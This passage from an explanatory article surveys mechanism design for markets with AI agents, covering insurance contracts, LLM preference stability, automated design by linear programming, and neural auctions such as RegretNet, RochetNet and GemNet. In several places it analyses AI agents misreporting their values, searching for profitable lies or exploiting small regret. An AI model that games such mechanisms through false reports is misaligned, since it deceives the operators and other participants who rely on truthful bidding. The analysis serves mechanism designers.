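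Chen proves that the contract's clauses together make honesty a dominant strategy against all five kinds of cheating, if the firm keeps the same model throughout and the insurer can detect every profitable lie. But a firm that doesn't cheat can still run a dangerous agent. Insurance may also make firms less careful. LawAI, a legal research organisation, has published an argument that insurers can still reduce harm when firms already had too little reason to be careful.

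### Whether agents' goals are stable enough

The theory assumes that an agent's payoffs stay the same between the test and the action. For Bergemann and colleagues' purposes, a preference can be just a compact description of consistent choices, and they don't claim that AI systems have inner desires. They expect commercial pressure to make AI systems' choices more consistent.

Some evidence suggests that language models have consistent preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes work by Mazeika and colleagues in which models' choices were 97% consistent when the order of the two options was swapped. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models ranked films similarly across runs, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93. Huang and Diggans found in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) that nine open-weight models' choices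 of flights, restaurants and products depended more on the model than on the wording of the prompt.

Choices that involve a conflict of interest look less stable. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem that set individual interest against group interest. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% of the time under a logically equivalent one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others' barely changed. These conflicts are more like the ones mechanisms have to manage than preferences about films are.

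Bergemann and colleagues suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. The theory then still holds but is less useful, because a test under one prompt is weak evidence of behaviour under another, and the mechanism's own instructions are part of the prompt. Carefully tuned rewards are the most sensitive to prompt changes. In the software example, a reward of 4 stops working if new wording raises the agent's payoff for releasing a bad update from 3 to 8. A block on writing to a database works whatever the agent's goals are. The contracts for model providers and insured firms are also less sensitive, since they depend on a company's interest in profit and not on the goals of its models.

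## Mechanism design as an optimisation problem

People devised the auctions, matching procedures and contracts described so far, usually by thinking of a rule and proving that it works for a whole class of settings. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed *automated mechanism design* in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), in which a computer searches for a mechanism for one case at a time. The designer lists the possible outcomes, each participant's possible types and their probabilities, and software looks for the truthful mechanism that best serves the designer's goal in that case. Conitzer and Sandholm already expected software agents to make manipulation more common, because an expert can write a manipulative strategy once and copy it to any number of agents.

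### The linear program

Let v be a list of reported types, one per participant, and let P(v) be its probability. The designer chooses x(a, v), the probability that the operator selects outcome a after the reports v, and pᵢ(v), the payment that participant i then makes. If participant i's true type is vᵢ and the reports are r, its expected utility is

Uᵢ(vᵢ, r) = Σₐ x(a, r) · vᵢ(a) − pᵢ(r)

A designer who wants revenue maximises

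Σᵥ P(v) · Σᵢ pᵢ(v)

subject to these constraints:

- **Probabilities:** Σₐ x(a, v) = 1 and x(a, v) ≥ 0, for every a and v
- **Strategyproofness:** Uᵢ(vᵢ, v) ≥ Uᵢ(vᵢ, (v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)), for every i, every v and every false report v′ᵢ
- **Participation:** Uᵢ(vᵢ, v) ≥ 0, for every i and v

A designer who cares about total value maximises Σᵥ P(v) · Σᵢ Σₐ x(a, v) · vᵢ(a) instead. If Bayesian incentive compatibility is enough, the strategyproofness constraint only has to hold on average over the other agents' types.

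The values and probabilities are known numbers, so the unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added. This makes the problem a *linear program*, which standard software can solve efficiently. The solution is optimal for the case the designer entered. Novikov describes automated design as a numerical solution without guarantees of optimality, which is fair for methods based on neural networks but not for linear programs.

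*Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's 2006 dissertation, reports early tests of this approach. In one, two bidders compete for one item, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The solver rediscovered the revenue-maximising auction that Roger Myerson had derived in 1981, in which the highest bidder wins unless both bids are below 0.5, in which case the seller keeps the item. For a case with two items, where economists knew no general solution, the solver found an auction with an expected revenue of 3.94, compared with 2.69 for VCG.

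The output of automated mechanism design can be a long table of outcomes that no participant has seen before. Sandholm's 2003 overview, *Automated Mechanism Design*, argues that this is not a fundamental problem, because participants only need to know that they should take part and tell the truth. But language models often bid below their value even in the familiar second-price auction, so telling them that the truth is best may not be enough to make them report it.

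### Dividing a painting

Conitzer's lecture slides *Automated mechanism design* illustrate the method with an arbitrator who must decide what happens to a divorcing couple's painting. Each spouse independently has a 20% chance of being strongly attached to the painting (the high type) and otherwise has the low type.

| Outcome for a spouse | High type | Low type |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the painting | 11,000 | 1,200 |
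| Painting goes to a museum | 6,000 | 1,100 |
| Other spouse gets the painting | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Painting is burned | 0 | 0 |

An arbitrator who knew both types could achieve an average total of 5,728 for the couple. The table below shows what is possible when the arbitrator has to ask them for their types. Any payments go outside the couple, so they count as a loss.

| Mechanism | Truthful in what sense | Couple's average total |
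|---|---|---|
| Best without payments or chance | Strategyproof | 4,160 |
| VCG | Strategyproof | 5,136 |
| Best without payments or chance | Bayesian | 5,248 |
| Best without payments, chance allowed | Bayesian | 5,510 |
| Best with payments and chance allowed | Bayesian | 5,688 |

The mechanism that scores 4,160 gives the painting to the same spouse whatever the two report. The one that scores 5,248 gives it to the museum if both report low, gives it to the spouse who reports high if only one does, and burns it if both report high.

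Burning the painting keeps low types honest. A truthful low type expects 0.8 × 1,100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 1,080. If it claims to be high, it gets the painting whenever the other spouse is low, which is worth 0.8 × 1,200 = 960 on average. If the museum took the painting after two high reports, lying would add another 0.2 × 1,100 = 220, for a total of 1,180, and low types would lie. Burning the painting reduces that 220 to zero. The expected loss from burning is also fairly small, because both spouses are high only 4% of the time.

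If the arbitrator can randomise, a 45% chance of burning the painting is enough to deter the lie. In the solver's version, when both report high, the husband gets the painting the other 55% of the time. When both report low, he gets it 57% of the time and his wife gets it 43% of the time.

With payments, the mechanism never needs to burn the painting. Conitzer's dissertation uses the same example on a different scale and finds a simple strategyproof mechanism. On the scale used here, the husband gets the painting unless his wife reports high, in which case she gets it and pays 200. The painting always goes to someone who values it most, and the average payment is only 40, so the total is 5,688. This equals the best Bayesian result without depending on what either spouse believes.

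An arbitrator who wants to maximise revenue burns the painting when both spouses report *low*. Giving it to the husband in that case would add 0.64 × 2,200 = 1,408 in value on average, which the arbitrator could collect. But a high-type husband, who values the painting at 11,000, could report *low* and get it on terms meant for someone who values it at 1,200. To remove his incentive to lie, the arbitrator would have to give up 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,800 = 1,568 on average. Burning the painting is therefore more profitable, and the arbitrator's expected revenue is 4,320.

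These solutions leave little room for error because the solver uses up any slack in the constraints. With the 45% risk of burning, a low type is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If it thinks the other spouse's chance of being high is 19% instead of 20%, it does better to lie. An AI agent that finds out the other spouse is low also gains by claiming to be high. The participation constraint can fail just as easily. When only the wife is high, the revenue-maximising mechanism charges her 13,750 for a painting worth 11,000 to her, and it makes up for this by giving her the painting for free when both are high. She gains nothing by staying out before she knows her husband's report, but if she learns that he reported low, she would rather leave than pay.

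### Why chance makes the problem easier

A designer who rules out chance must set every x(a, v) to 0 or 1. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best mechanism is then *NP-complete*, even with two participants and no payments. This means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

A proof in Conitzer's dissertation shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a network of points, some of them linked, and a single participant with one possible type per point. The designer wants to give each type its own special outcome, but each type values its own special outcome at 0 and that of any linked type at 1. If two linked types both received their special outcomes, each would want the other's, and no payments could make both report truthfully. The designer can therefore give special outcomes only to a set of types with no links between them, and finding the largest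 such set is a well-known NP-hard problem.

If a mechanism can choose outcomes at random, any mixture of two truthful mechanisms is also truthful, so the solver can move gradually towards the optimum instead of trying combinations. The designer can still set probabilities to 0 or 1, so allowing randomness never makes the best result worse and sometimes improves it. Suppose a seller has items A and B and one buyer. The buyer wants only A and values it at 1 with probability 0.3, wants only B and values it at 1 with probability 0.3, and is happy with either at 0.75 with probability 0.4. The best mechanism without randomness earns 0.825 on average. If the seller offers A to the flexible type for 0.75, the type that wants only A can pretend to be flexible and also pay 0.75. The seller can instead offer the flexible type a lottery for 0.75 that yields A with probability 0.75 and B otherwise. The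 lottery is worth only 0.75 to the type that wants only A, so that type no longer gains by pretending, and average revenue rises to 0.9.

Participants may not accept a lottery, and they would have to trust the operator to run it fairly. Some problems are easy even without randomness. For example, VCG maximises total value if payments are allowed and don't count as a loss. But Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, lists as unsolved whether an efficient algorithm can find the best deterministic strategyproof mechanism when payments must sum to zero.

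### How fast the program grows

"Efficient" here is relative to the size of the program, which grows quickly. Two bidders with 100 types each can send 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations of reports. Each bidder has 99 possible lies for each combination, so there are 2 × 10,000 × 99 = 1.98 million strategyproofness constraints. The Bayesian version needs only 2 × 100 × 99 = 19,800, because it averages over the other bidder's types. Preventing the two bidders from gaining by lying together would require considering 9,999 joint lies for each combination, or about 100 million constraints.

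A bidder has 100 types if there are two items and ten possible values for each. A third item raises this to 1,000 types and the number of strategyproofness constraints to about 2 billion. In Conitzer's early tests with four outcomes and four types per participant, increasing the number of participants from two to five raised the time needed to find a randomised strategyproof mechanism from under 0.01 seconds to 48 seconds, and a deterministic one from 0.02 to 710 seconds. Computers are much faster now, but solving time still rises steeply as participants are added.

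Symmetry between bidders and items does not always make the best auction easy to compute. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, study auctions in which every bidder's value for every item comes independently from the same distribution. If there are only two possible values, they can write down the best strategyproof auction for any number of bidders and items. If the number of possible values can grow, finding the maximum revenue is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem, even with one bidder or two items. In their hard cases with one bidder, the best auction simply sells all the items as a bundle at one of two known prices, but it is hard to work out which price earns more. For two items, an efficient algorithm exists for the Bayesian version, so the stronger guarantee of strategyproofness also requires more computation.

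### Types that the program leaves out

Real values are rarely limited to a short list, so designers usually round them to a grid. The resulting mechanism is truthful for types on the grid but may not be for types between them. Suppose a buyer's value can be anything from 0 to 10, but the program contains only the types 4 and 10, which it treats as equally likely. The best price is 10, which earns 5 on average, while a price of 4 earns 4. If the operator rounds a value of 9 up to 10, the buyer pays 10 and loses 1, so it would do better to report 4 and buy nothing.

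With one buyer, the designer can fix this by publishing the menu and letting the buyer choose. The mechanism is then exactly truthful for every value, but buyers with a value of 9 no longer buy, and revenue may fall short of the program's estimate. With several bidders, the designer could end up promising the same item to two of them if each chooses from its own menu.

General methods can remove the remaining incentive to lie from a Bayesian mechanism in which no type can gain more than a small amount ε on average by lying. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, draw a graph of each participant's types, with an arrow from one type to another if the first would gain by posing as the second. If the arrows form a loop, they rotate the types' outcomes and payments around it, using probabilities when some types are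 more likely than others. Otherwise they lower payments until the incentive to lie disappears. The resulting mechanism is exactly Bayesian incentive compatible and loses no total value. Revenue falls by at most ε times the total number of types, so two bidders with 10,000 types each and an ε of 0.0001 euros could cost the seller up to 2 euros per auction.

*An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and Velegkas, 2019) gives a way to convert an ε-BIC mechanism into a BIC one. The revenue loss doesn't grow with the number of types, but the conversion can reduce total value. It builds on earlier methods that run a small VCG auction in which a participant's type competes with randomly drawn types for stand-in types, which then enter the original mechanism.

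Conitzer and colleagues warn that even when ε is small, participants who use a mechanism repeatedly may discover a lie that reliably benefits them, and the mechanism can then lose its good properties. An AI agent that takes part in thousands of auctions has the data to find such a lie and a reason to look for it. The repairs remove the incentive to lie only on average, so they don't protect against an agent that knows its rivals' types.

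A grid can also be used to calculate an upper limit on revenue. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, prove that if values are spread evenly and the designer rounds them all up, the best strategyproof revenue on the grid is at least the best revenue for the original values. They used this to calculate limits for two-item auctions. The limits are within 1.8% of the best known auction's revenue with two bidders and within 3.7% with three, so those auctions leave little room for improvement.

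### Weighted versions of VCG

Another way to avoid millions of constraints is to search only among mechanisms that are certain to be strategyproof. An *affine maximiser* gives each participant a positive weight wᵢ and each outcome a bonus λ(a), both fixed in advance. It then selects the outcome a* with the highest

Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ(a) + λ(a)

Participant i pays the weighted loss that it causes the others, divided by its own weight:

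pᵢ = (1/wᵢ) · [maxₐ (Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ · vⱼ(a) + λ(a)) − (Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ · vⱼ(a*) + λ(a*))]

With equal weights and no bonuses, this mechanism is VCG. It is strategyproof for any weights and bonuses, for the same reason VCG is, so the designer can adjust them freely to raise revenue.

In the auction where A, B and C value the item at 10, 7 and 4, A normally wins and pays 7. A bonus of 8 for the outcome where the seller keeps the item acts as a minimum price and raises A's payment to 8. Multiplying B's bid by 1.3 raises A's payment to 9.1. But if B's bid is multiplied by 1.5, it counts as 10.5, so B wins and pays 10/1.5, or about 6.67.

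By Roberts' theorem, a designer loses nothing by searching only this family if there are at least three outcomes and participants may place any value on any of them. Curry, Fan and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey, *Automated Mechanism Design*, that auctions rarely meet these conditions, because bidders would have to be able to place any value, positive or negative, on the items their rivals receive. If bidders care only about their own items, other strategyproof auctions exist. For example, a seller can offer the item to A for 8 and, if A refuses, to B for 6. No weights and bonuses reproduce this rule, because B's value never affects A's price. A designer who considers only affine maximisers, including the neural versions, may therefore miss the best auction.

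### Learning the rules from past data

A designer who doesn't know the distribution of types but has a record of past types can choose the mechanism that would have earned the most on that record. That mechanism may have done well by luck. *Sample complexity* is the number of observations needed to make this unlikely.

Suppose there are N candidate mechanisms, each earning between 0 and H per auction. By a standard inequality, the average revenue of every candidate on the record will be within ε of its true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of observations is at least

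H² · ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

With H = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 5%, a designer needs about 2,120 observations for 1,000 candidates and only about 3,500 for a million. The candidate that did best on those observations then earns at most 2ε = 1 less than the truly best one.

Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, use a count of this kind to cover auctions of many items, although nobody knows what the best such auctions look like. They count only the auctions that are optimal for some small, rounded data set, and prove that one of these is always close to the best. The promises differ by class:

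| Class of auctions | What enough samples promise | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One item | Close to maximum revenue, exactly strategyproof and efficient to compute | Each type must be a single number |
| Simple auctions of several items | Close to the best simple auction | May earn only a fraction of the maximum |
| Affine maximisers | Close to the best affine maximiser, exactly strategyproof | May miss better auctions |
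| Any auction of several items | Close to the best approximately Bayesian incentive compatible auction | No efficient algorithm known |

The number of samples needed for the last guarantee grows only polynomially with the numbers of bidders and items, but the guarantee requires values to be independent across bidders and items. If one bidder's values for different items are correlated, no polynomial number of samples is enough in general. With a single bidder and independent values, the learned auction can be exactly truthful. With several bidders, the known ways to make it exactly truthful would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of items.

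All these bounds assume that the record contains true types. AI agents that return after each update have a reason to misreport their types, because strategyproofness covers only the current auction and not the effect of a bid on later prices.

### Does tailoring avoid the impossibility theorems?

Conitzer and Sandholm argued that a mechanism tailored to a particular setting may get around results such as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because it only has to work for preferences that can occur. In 2003, Sandholm reported that automated design had circumvented the impossibility of combining efficiency, a balanced budget and voluntary participation.

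The evidence is an example with two participants and a bridge that costs 6 to build. The first participant values it at 10 with probability 60% and otherwise at 1, and the second values it at 11 with probability 40% and otherwise at 2. The solver found a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism that builds the bridge exactly when it is worth more than it costs, collects exactly 6, and never charges anyone more than the bridge is worth to them.

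| First participant's value | Second participant's value | Decision | First pays | Second pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Don't build | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | Build | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | Build | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | Build | 0.67 | 5.33 |

The theorem still holds, because it says only that no mechanism achieves all this in *every* setting. The result also depends on what participants believe about each other's values. A second participant with a value of 11 expects to gain 5.4 whether it reports 11 or 2. If its agent learns that the first participant's value is 10, reporting 2 raises its gain from 5.67 to 9. When the solver was restricted to strategyproof mechanisms, the bridge could be built only two thirds of the time for values of 1 and 11, which loses about 5% of the achievable gains.

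So tailoring replaces an impossibility with a need for information. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, measures how much information is needed for group decisions with payments. The mechanism must be strategyproof and efficient, leave nobody worse off and need no subsidy. Suppose n participants can gain a total of S by changing the status quo, and the designer knows that S is at most r. A mechanism similar to VCG can leave each participant with

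S − r(n − 1)/n

For two landowners with r = 100, each ends up with S − 50. If S is 80, each gains 30 and the remaining 20 leaves the group. If S is 40, each loses 10. If S is 120, each is due 70, so together they are due 20 more than the agreement is worth. The mechanism therefore works only if S is between 50 and 100, or if there is nothing to gain and the status quo stays. With ten participants, S must be between 90 and 100. If no money may leave the group, the designer has to know S exactly. Nakamura proves that these requirements can't be loosened by merging or widening the ranges.

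The designer needs a source for this information other than the participants' own claims, since they would have a reason to distort it. Sandholm's best example is a large company that has bought from the same suppliers for years and knows a lot about their costs. He adds that a seller can't maximise revenue without using some knowledge of the buyers. Both points are fair but apply less well to a market open to unfamiliar AI agents. A tailored mechanism's guarantee covers only the types on the designer's list, and that list is hard to write for agents whose goals and abilities are unknown.

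## Mechanisms represented by neural networks

A neural network can represent a mechanism's rules more compactly than a linear program and without a grid of types. It takes any set of bids as input and computes an outcome and payments. The designer starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine the network's output, and repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction raises average revenue on sample bids. Researchers call this approach *differentiable economics*.

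The main difficulty in representing a mechanism with a neural network is ensuring that agents cannot profit by lying. Some designs only penalise profitable lies during training, while others restrict the network to rules under which no lie can be profitable.

### RegretNet

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced *RegretNet*, which combines two networks, each of which takes every bidder's bid for every item as input.

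The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item. Its last layer makes the probabilities for an item, including the probability that the seller keeps it, add up to 1. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported expected value of its allocation. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than the expected value of its allocation. For example, a bidder that bids 0.8 for an item, gets it with probability 0.5 and has a fraction of 0.75 pays 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3.

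Nothing in this structure makes truthful bidding best, so training has to discourage profitable lies:

1. Draw 128 sets of true values from the assumed distribution.
2. For each bidder in each set, search for the best lie. The search starts from a false report, calculates which small changes to it would raise the bidder's utility, and makes them. It repeats this 25 times.
3. Subtract the bidder's truthful utility from its utility under the best lie found. The average difference for bidder i is its estimated regret, rᵢ.
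4. Adjust both networks to reduce the loss below.
5. After every 100 batches, increase each λᵢ by ρ · rᵢ.

The loss is an *augmented Lagrangian*, a standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty:

loss = −(average revenue) + Σᵢ λᵢ · rᵢ + (ρ/2) · (Σᵢ rᵢ)²

Suppose one version of a single-bidder auction earns 0.56 with a regret of 0.01, and another earns 0.55 with no regret. If λ is 0.5 and ρ is 1, the losses are about −0.555 and −0.55, so training favours the auction that rewards lying. If λ has grown to 5, they are about −0.51 and −0.55, and training favours the truthful one. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) points out that the initial weights and how fast they grow control this trade-off between revenue and regret.

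Dütting and colleagues trained their networks on 640,000 sets of values and tested them on 10,000 new ones. Values lie between 0 and 1 unless the table gives another range.

| Setting | Benchmark revenue | RegretNet revenue | Measured average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, two items | 0.550 (optimum) | 0.554 | below 0.001 |
| One buyer, items worth 4–16 and 4–7 | 9.781 (optimum) | 9.734 | below 0.001 |
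| Two bidders, two items | 0.862 (affine maximiser from an earlier search) | 0.878 | below 0.001 |
| One buyer, ten items | 3.457 (one price for the whole bundle) | 3.461 | below 0.003 |

In the first row, RegretNet earns more than the best strategyproof auction, which is possible only because RegretNet isn't quite strategyproof. The last row shows that a complicated auction may gain very little over a simple one.

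For two bidders and three items, a linear program with five possible values per item took 69 hours to solve, while RegretNet took about nine hours. When continuous values were rounded to the linear program's grid, its auction had an average regret of 0.019 and sometimes charged bidders more than their items were worth to them. RegretNet's regret was below 0.001. Dütting and colleagues also prove that, with enough training samples, revenue and regret for new bidders from the same distribution are close to those in training.

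### Why low average regret is not enough

An average regret of 0.001 could mean that every set of values offers a gain of 0.001, or that 1% of them offer a gain of 0.1 and the rest offer nothing. In the second case, an AI agent that takes part in 100,000 auctions would have about 1,000 opportunities to gain 0.1.

The agent would have to know its rivals' bids to collect the full gain. But an agent with a copy of the network can run the same search that the designer used in training, and run it for longer. The average also depends on the assumed distribution, so situations that were rare in training may become common if users' values change.

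The designer's search can also miss the best lie because it improves a report in small steps. It may stop at a lie that no small change would improve, even though a very different lie would earn more. Dütting and colleagues reduced this risk in their final tests by searching from 1,000 starting points for 2,000 steps each. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) cites work showing that networks can appear truthful in training and then fail against a stronger search.

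*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) replaced this search with an exact one. Each unit in the paper's network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so an integer program can describe each unit with one yes-or-no variable and some linear constraints. The solver then finds the best possible lie for one bidder, given one set of true values for all the bidders.

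On average, the ordinary search found only about 60–80% of the true regret. In auctions with two bidders and two items, the true average was between 0.01 and 0.02, out of a maximum possible gain of 2, but regret was about 0.1 for a few sets of values. These networks performed somewhat worse than the original RegretNet, so the figures don't apply directly to it, but regret can be much higher for some sets of values even when the average is low.

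With two bidders and two items, each exact search took between 2 and 17 seconds on average. With three items it took 161 seconds, so checking one bidder for 1,000 sets of values would have taken nearly two days on Curry and colleagues' desktop computer. The three-item search used a simplified network that no longer guaranteed individual rationality. In smaller auctions, this network design overcharged truthful bidders in about 5% of cases, by less than 0.01.

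A certificate covers only the set of values it was computed for. If 1,000 randomly drawn sets all pass, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of sets would fail. Profitable lies could still exist in the remaining cases, and an agent may be looking for them.

### Menus for one buyer

If a seller has only one buyer, a network can make profitable lies impossible. A menu is strategyproof whatever its options and prices, so the designer can train the menu itself. Dütting and colleagues do this with *RochetNet*. Each option j consists of a list wⱼ of probabilities, one per item, and a price pⱼ. A buyer with values v gets the utility

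u(v) = max(0, w₁ · v − p₁, w₂ · v − p₂, …)

where wⱼ · v is the expected value of option j. The 0 stands for buying nothing.

Each option's utility is a straight line or flat surface when plotted against the buyer's values. The buyer's utility u is the highest of these at each point, so it is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. The slope of u along an item's value is the probability of getting that item. In 1987 Jean-Charles Rochet proved that every strategyproof mechanism for one buyer produces a convex utility function of this kind, so a long enough menu can come as close as the designer likes to the best mechanism.

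For two items with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent had derived the best menu in 2006. Either item costs 2/3 and the pair costs (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862. A buyer with values of 0.5 and 0.6 faces these options:

| Option | Value | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First item | 0.5 | 0.667 | −0.167 |
| Second item | 0.6 | 0.667 | −0.067 |
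| Both items | 1.1 | 0.862 | 0.238 |

The buyer takes both items, although it wouldn't buy either alone. A buyer with values of 0.1 and 0.8 takes only the second item and gains 0.133, since it would gain only 0.038 from the pair. Selling the items separately at their best prices earns 0.5 on average, while this menu earns about 0.55.

RochetNet also earned 0.550 in this setting and closely reproduced the optimal pattern of sales. It started with 1,000 options and trained in under ten minutes. A small price change usually leaves the buyer's choice unchanged, which would give the training process little information to learn from. The network therefore spreads the choice smoothly over the best options during training and uses the buyer's exact choice afterwards.

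Dütting and colleagues built another exactly strategyproof network, *MyersonNet*, for one item and several bidders. It applies a learned increasing function to each bid, runs a second-price auction on the results and converts the price back into money. With three bidders and values between 0 and 1, its revenue was 0.531, which is optimal, compared with 0.500 for an ordinary second-price auction.

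### When several bidders choose from menus

Suppose A values an item at 10, B values it at 7, and each can buy it for half of the other's bid. A's price is 3.5 and B's is 5, so both want to buy the item and their menus are incompatible.

Tossing a coin to decide who gets the item doesn't solve the problem, because A can still gain by misreporting. If A is honest, it gets the item half the time and gains 3.25 on average. If it bids 15 instead, B's price rises to 7.5 and B drops out, so A gets the item for certain and gains 6.5. A's report still doesn't affect its own menu, but it now affects A's chance of getting what it chooses.

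Affine maximisers, the weighted versions of VCG, avoid this problem because they choose one outcome for everybody. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) trains the participants' weights, the outcomes' bonuses and a list of lotteries from which the operator chooses. The resulting auction is exactly strategyproof but, like other affine maximisers, may fall short of the best auction.

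*GemNet*, from Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, gives each bidder its own menu and changes the prices until the menus no longer clash. It works in three stages:

1. **Training.** For each bidder, a network reads only the other bidders' bids and produces a menu, usually with 300 options. Training rewards revenue and penalises choices that together allocate more than is available. The researchers kept versions in which clashes were rare, at most 0.1% or 0.5% depending on the task.
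2. **Price adjustment.** The designer sets up a grid of possible values. For each combination of the others' values, an integer program finds the smallest price changes that make the bidder prefer an option that fits with what the others take. The bidder must prefer it by at least a margin s, for each of its own values on the grid. A solution always exists, because the program can raise prices until the bidder prefers to buy nothing.
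3. **Values between grid points.** The designer limits how fast the networks' outputs can change and makes s large enough that no option's utility changes by more than s/2 between a grid point and the values around it. The bidder's favourite option then loses at most s/2 and any other gains at most s/2, so the choice stays the same. A second margin allows for small changes in the probabilities themselves.

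A bidder's own report never affects its menu or its price adjustments, and the bidders' choices never conflict, so the auction is exactly strategyproof for every possible value.

For two bidders and two items, the basic method required solving 10,000 integer programs, each with about 550,000 yes-or-no variables. Each program would have taken nearly three hours, so solving them one after another would have taken about three years. Wang and colleagues reduced the total time to roughly an hour, mainly by skipping grid points without clashes and ignoring options that no bidder would choose. The grid still grows exponentially with the numbers of bidders and items.

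The table compares average revenue when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a bundle is worth the sum of its items. *AMenuNet* is an affine maximiser designed by a *transformer*, the type of network behind language models. The last column gives the result of RegretNet or a later variant, whichever is better, with measured regret in brackets.

| Bidders and items | VCG | Best separate auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or variant |
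|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 (0.0005) |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 1.667 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 (0.0015) |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | 1.499 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 (0.0018) |
| 3 bidders, 5 items | 2.500 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 (0.0110) |

Wang and colleagues also give slightly different GemNet figures for the first row (0.898) and the third (1.655), so small gaps in the table may not be reliable. GemNet's lead over AMenuNet is about 2% in the smallest auction and 12% in the largest. With three bidders and three items, AMenuNet sometimes gives an item to a bidder who values it at zero, while GemNet's allocations resemble the known optimum for one buyer.

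For two items, the best auction is known when each bidder's value for each item is either low or high. GemNet came within 0.02% of that auction's revenue in all seven cases that Wang and colleagues tried. In one case, the optimal revenue was 12.74, AMenuNet earned 10.29, and the RegretNet figure was 12.81, with a regret of 0.01. Price adjustment even raised GemNet's revenue from 12.71 to 12.74, because training had found the right allocation but not quite the right prices.

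### Correlated values and a repair step

In the optimal auction for one item and independent values, the bidder with the highest virtual value wins. An allocation rule is *monotone* if a winner who raises its bid still wins. If values are correlated, bidder A's bid also contains information about bidder B's value. Raising A's bid can then raise B's virtual value enough that B wins instead, so the rule may no longer be monotone.

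Suppose bidder A wins with bids between 5 and 6, loses with bids between 6 and 7, and wins again above 7. If A values the item at 6.5, it loses by bidding honestly but can win at a profit by bidding 5.5. A single-item auction without lotteries can be strategyproof only if it is monotone, meaning that raising a winning bid never makes it lose, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. When bidders' values are correlated, finding the best such auction is NP-hard, even approximately.

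In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) train a small neural network to imitate a rule that awards the item to the bidder with the highest score, where the score is closely related to the virtual value. The network is too small to reproduce every detail of the rule, which helps because it often smooths over the places where the rule isn't monotone.

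An integer program then checks whether the network is monotone for all possible bids. If it isn't, the program returns counterexamples, and the designer trains the network on them. If the network still isn't monotone, a repair step raises the winner's price to a level above which the bidder always wins. In A's case the price would rise to 7, and A would no longer win with a bid of 5.5. Raising a bidder's price further never breaks monotonicity, so as a last step the designer can raise prices wherever that increases expected revenue.

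This check covers every set of bids, unlike the certificates of Curry and colleagues, which cover one set of true values at a time. The check is feasible because the network is very small and selling one item requires only a simple monotonicity condition.

In their main comparison, the resulting auctions earned on average 0.26% less than an upper limit that a strategyproof auction generally can't reach. The best competing method fell 2.7% short of that limit. It was a version of RegretNet that Guo and colleagues made exactly strategyproof by verifying its allocation network and calculating payments from that network. The repair step was worthwhile for two distributions that the researchers designed to be difficult. Hundreds of hours of retraining without the full set of techniques produced monotone auctions that earned much less.

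### Menus for matching markets

In *MenuNet*, Sun and Yokoo (2026) apply menus to school choice without payments, in systems where schools may exceed their target sizes by a limited total amount. Such systems may have no match that is both fair and free of waste. A match is fair if no student loses a place they want to a student with lower priority, and free of waste if no student misses a place they want that the system could have given them.

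For each student, the network reads the schools' priorities, the capacities and the *other* students' preferences. It outputs the probability that each school is open to that student. The student then gets the open school they ranked highest. Suppose a student's favourite school is open with probability 0.5 and their second choice with probability 0.8, and they value the two at 1 and 0.6. An honest ranking gives them an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.74. Reversing the ranking gives them 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.58. Truthful ranking is always best, because a student's own report can't change these probabilities.

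In simulations, MenuNet produced less unfairness than random serial dictatorship and less waste than deferred acceptance. However, its capacity limits hold only on average. If four students each have an independent 50% chance of a place at a school with two seats, the expected number admitted is two, but there is a 31% chance that more than two get in. A lottery that coordinates the students' draws could reduce this problem.

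### Transformers for advertising feeds

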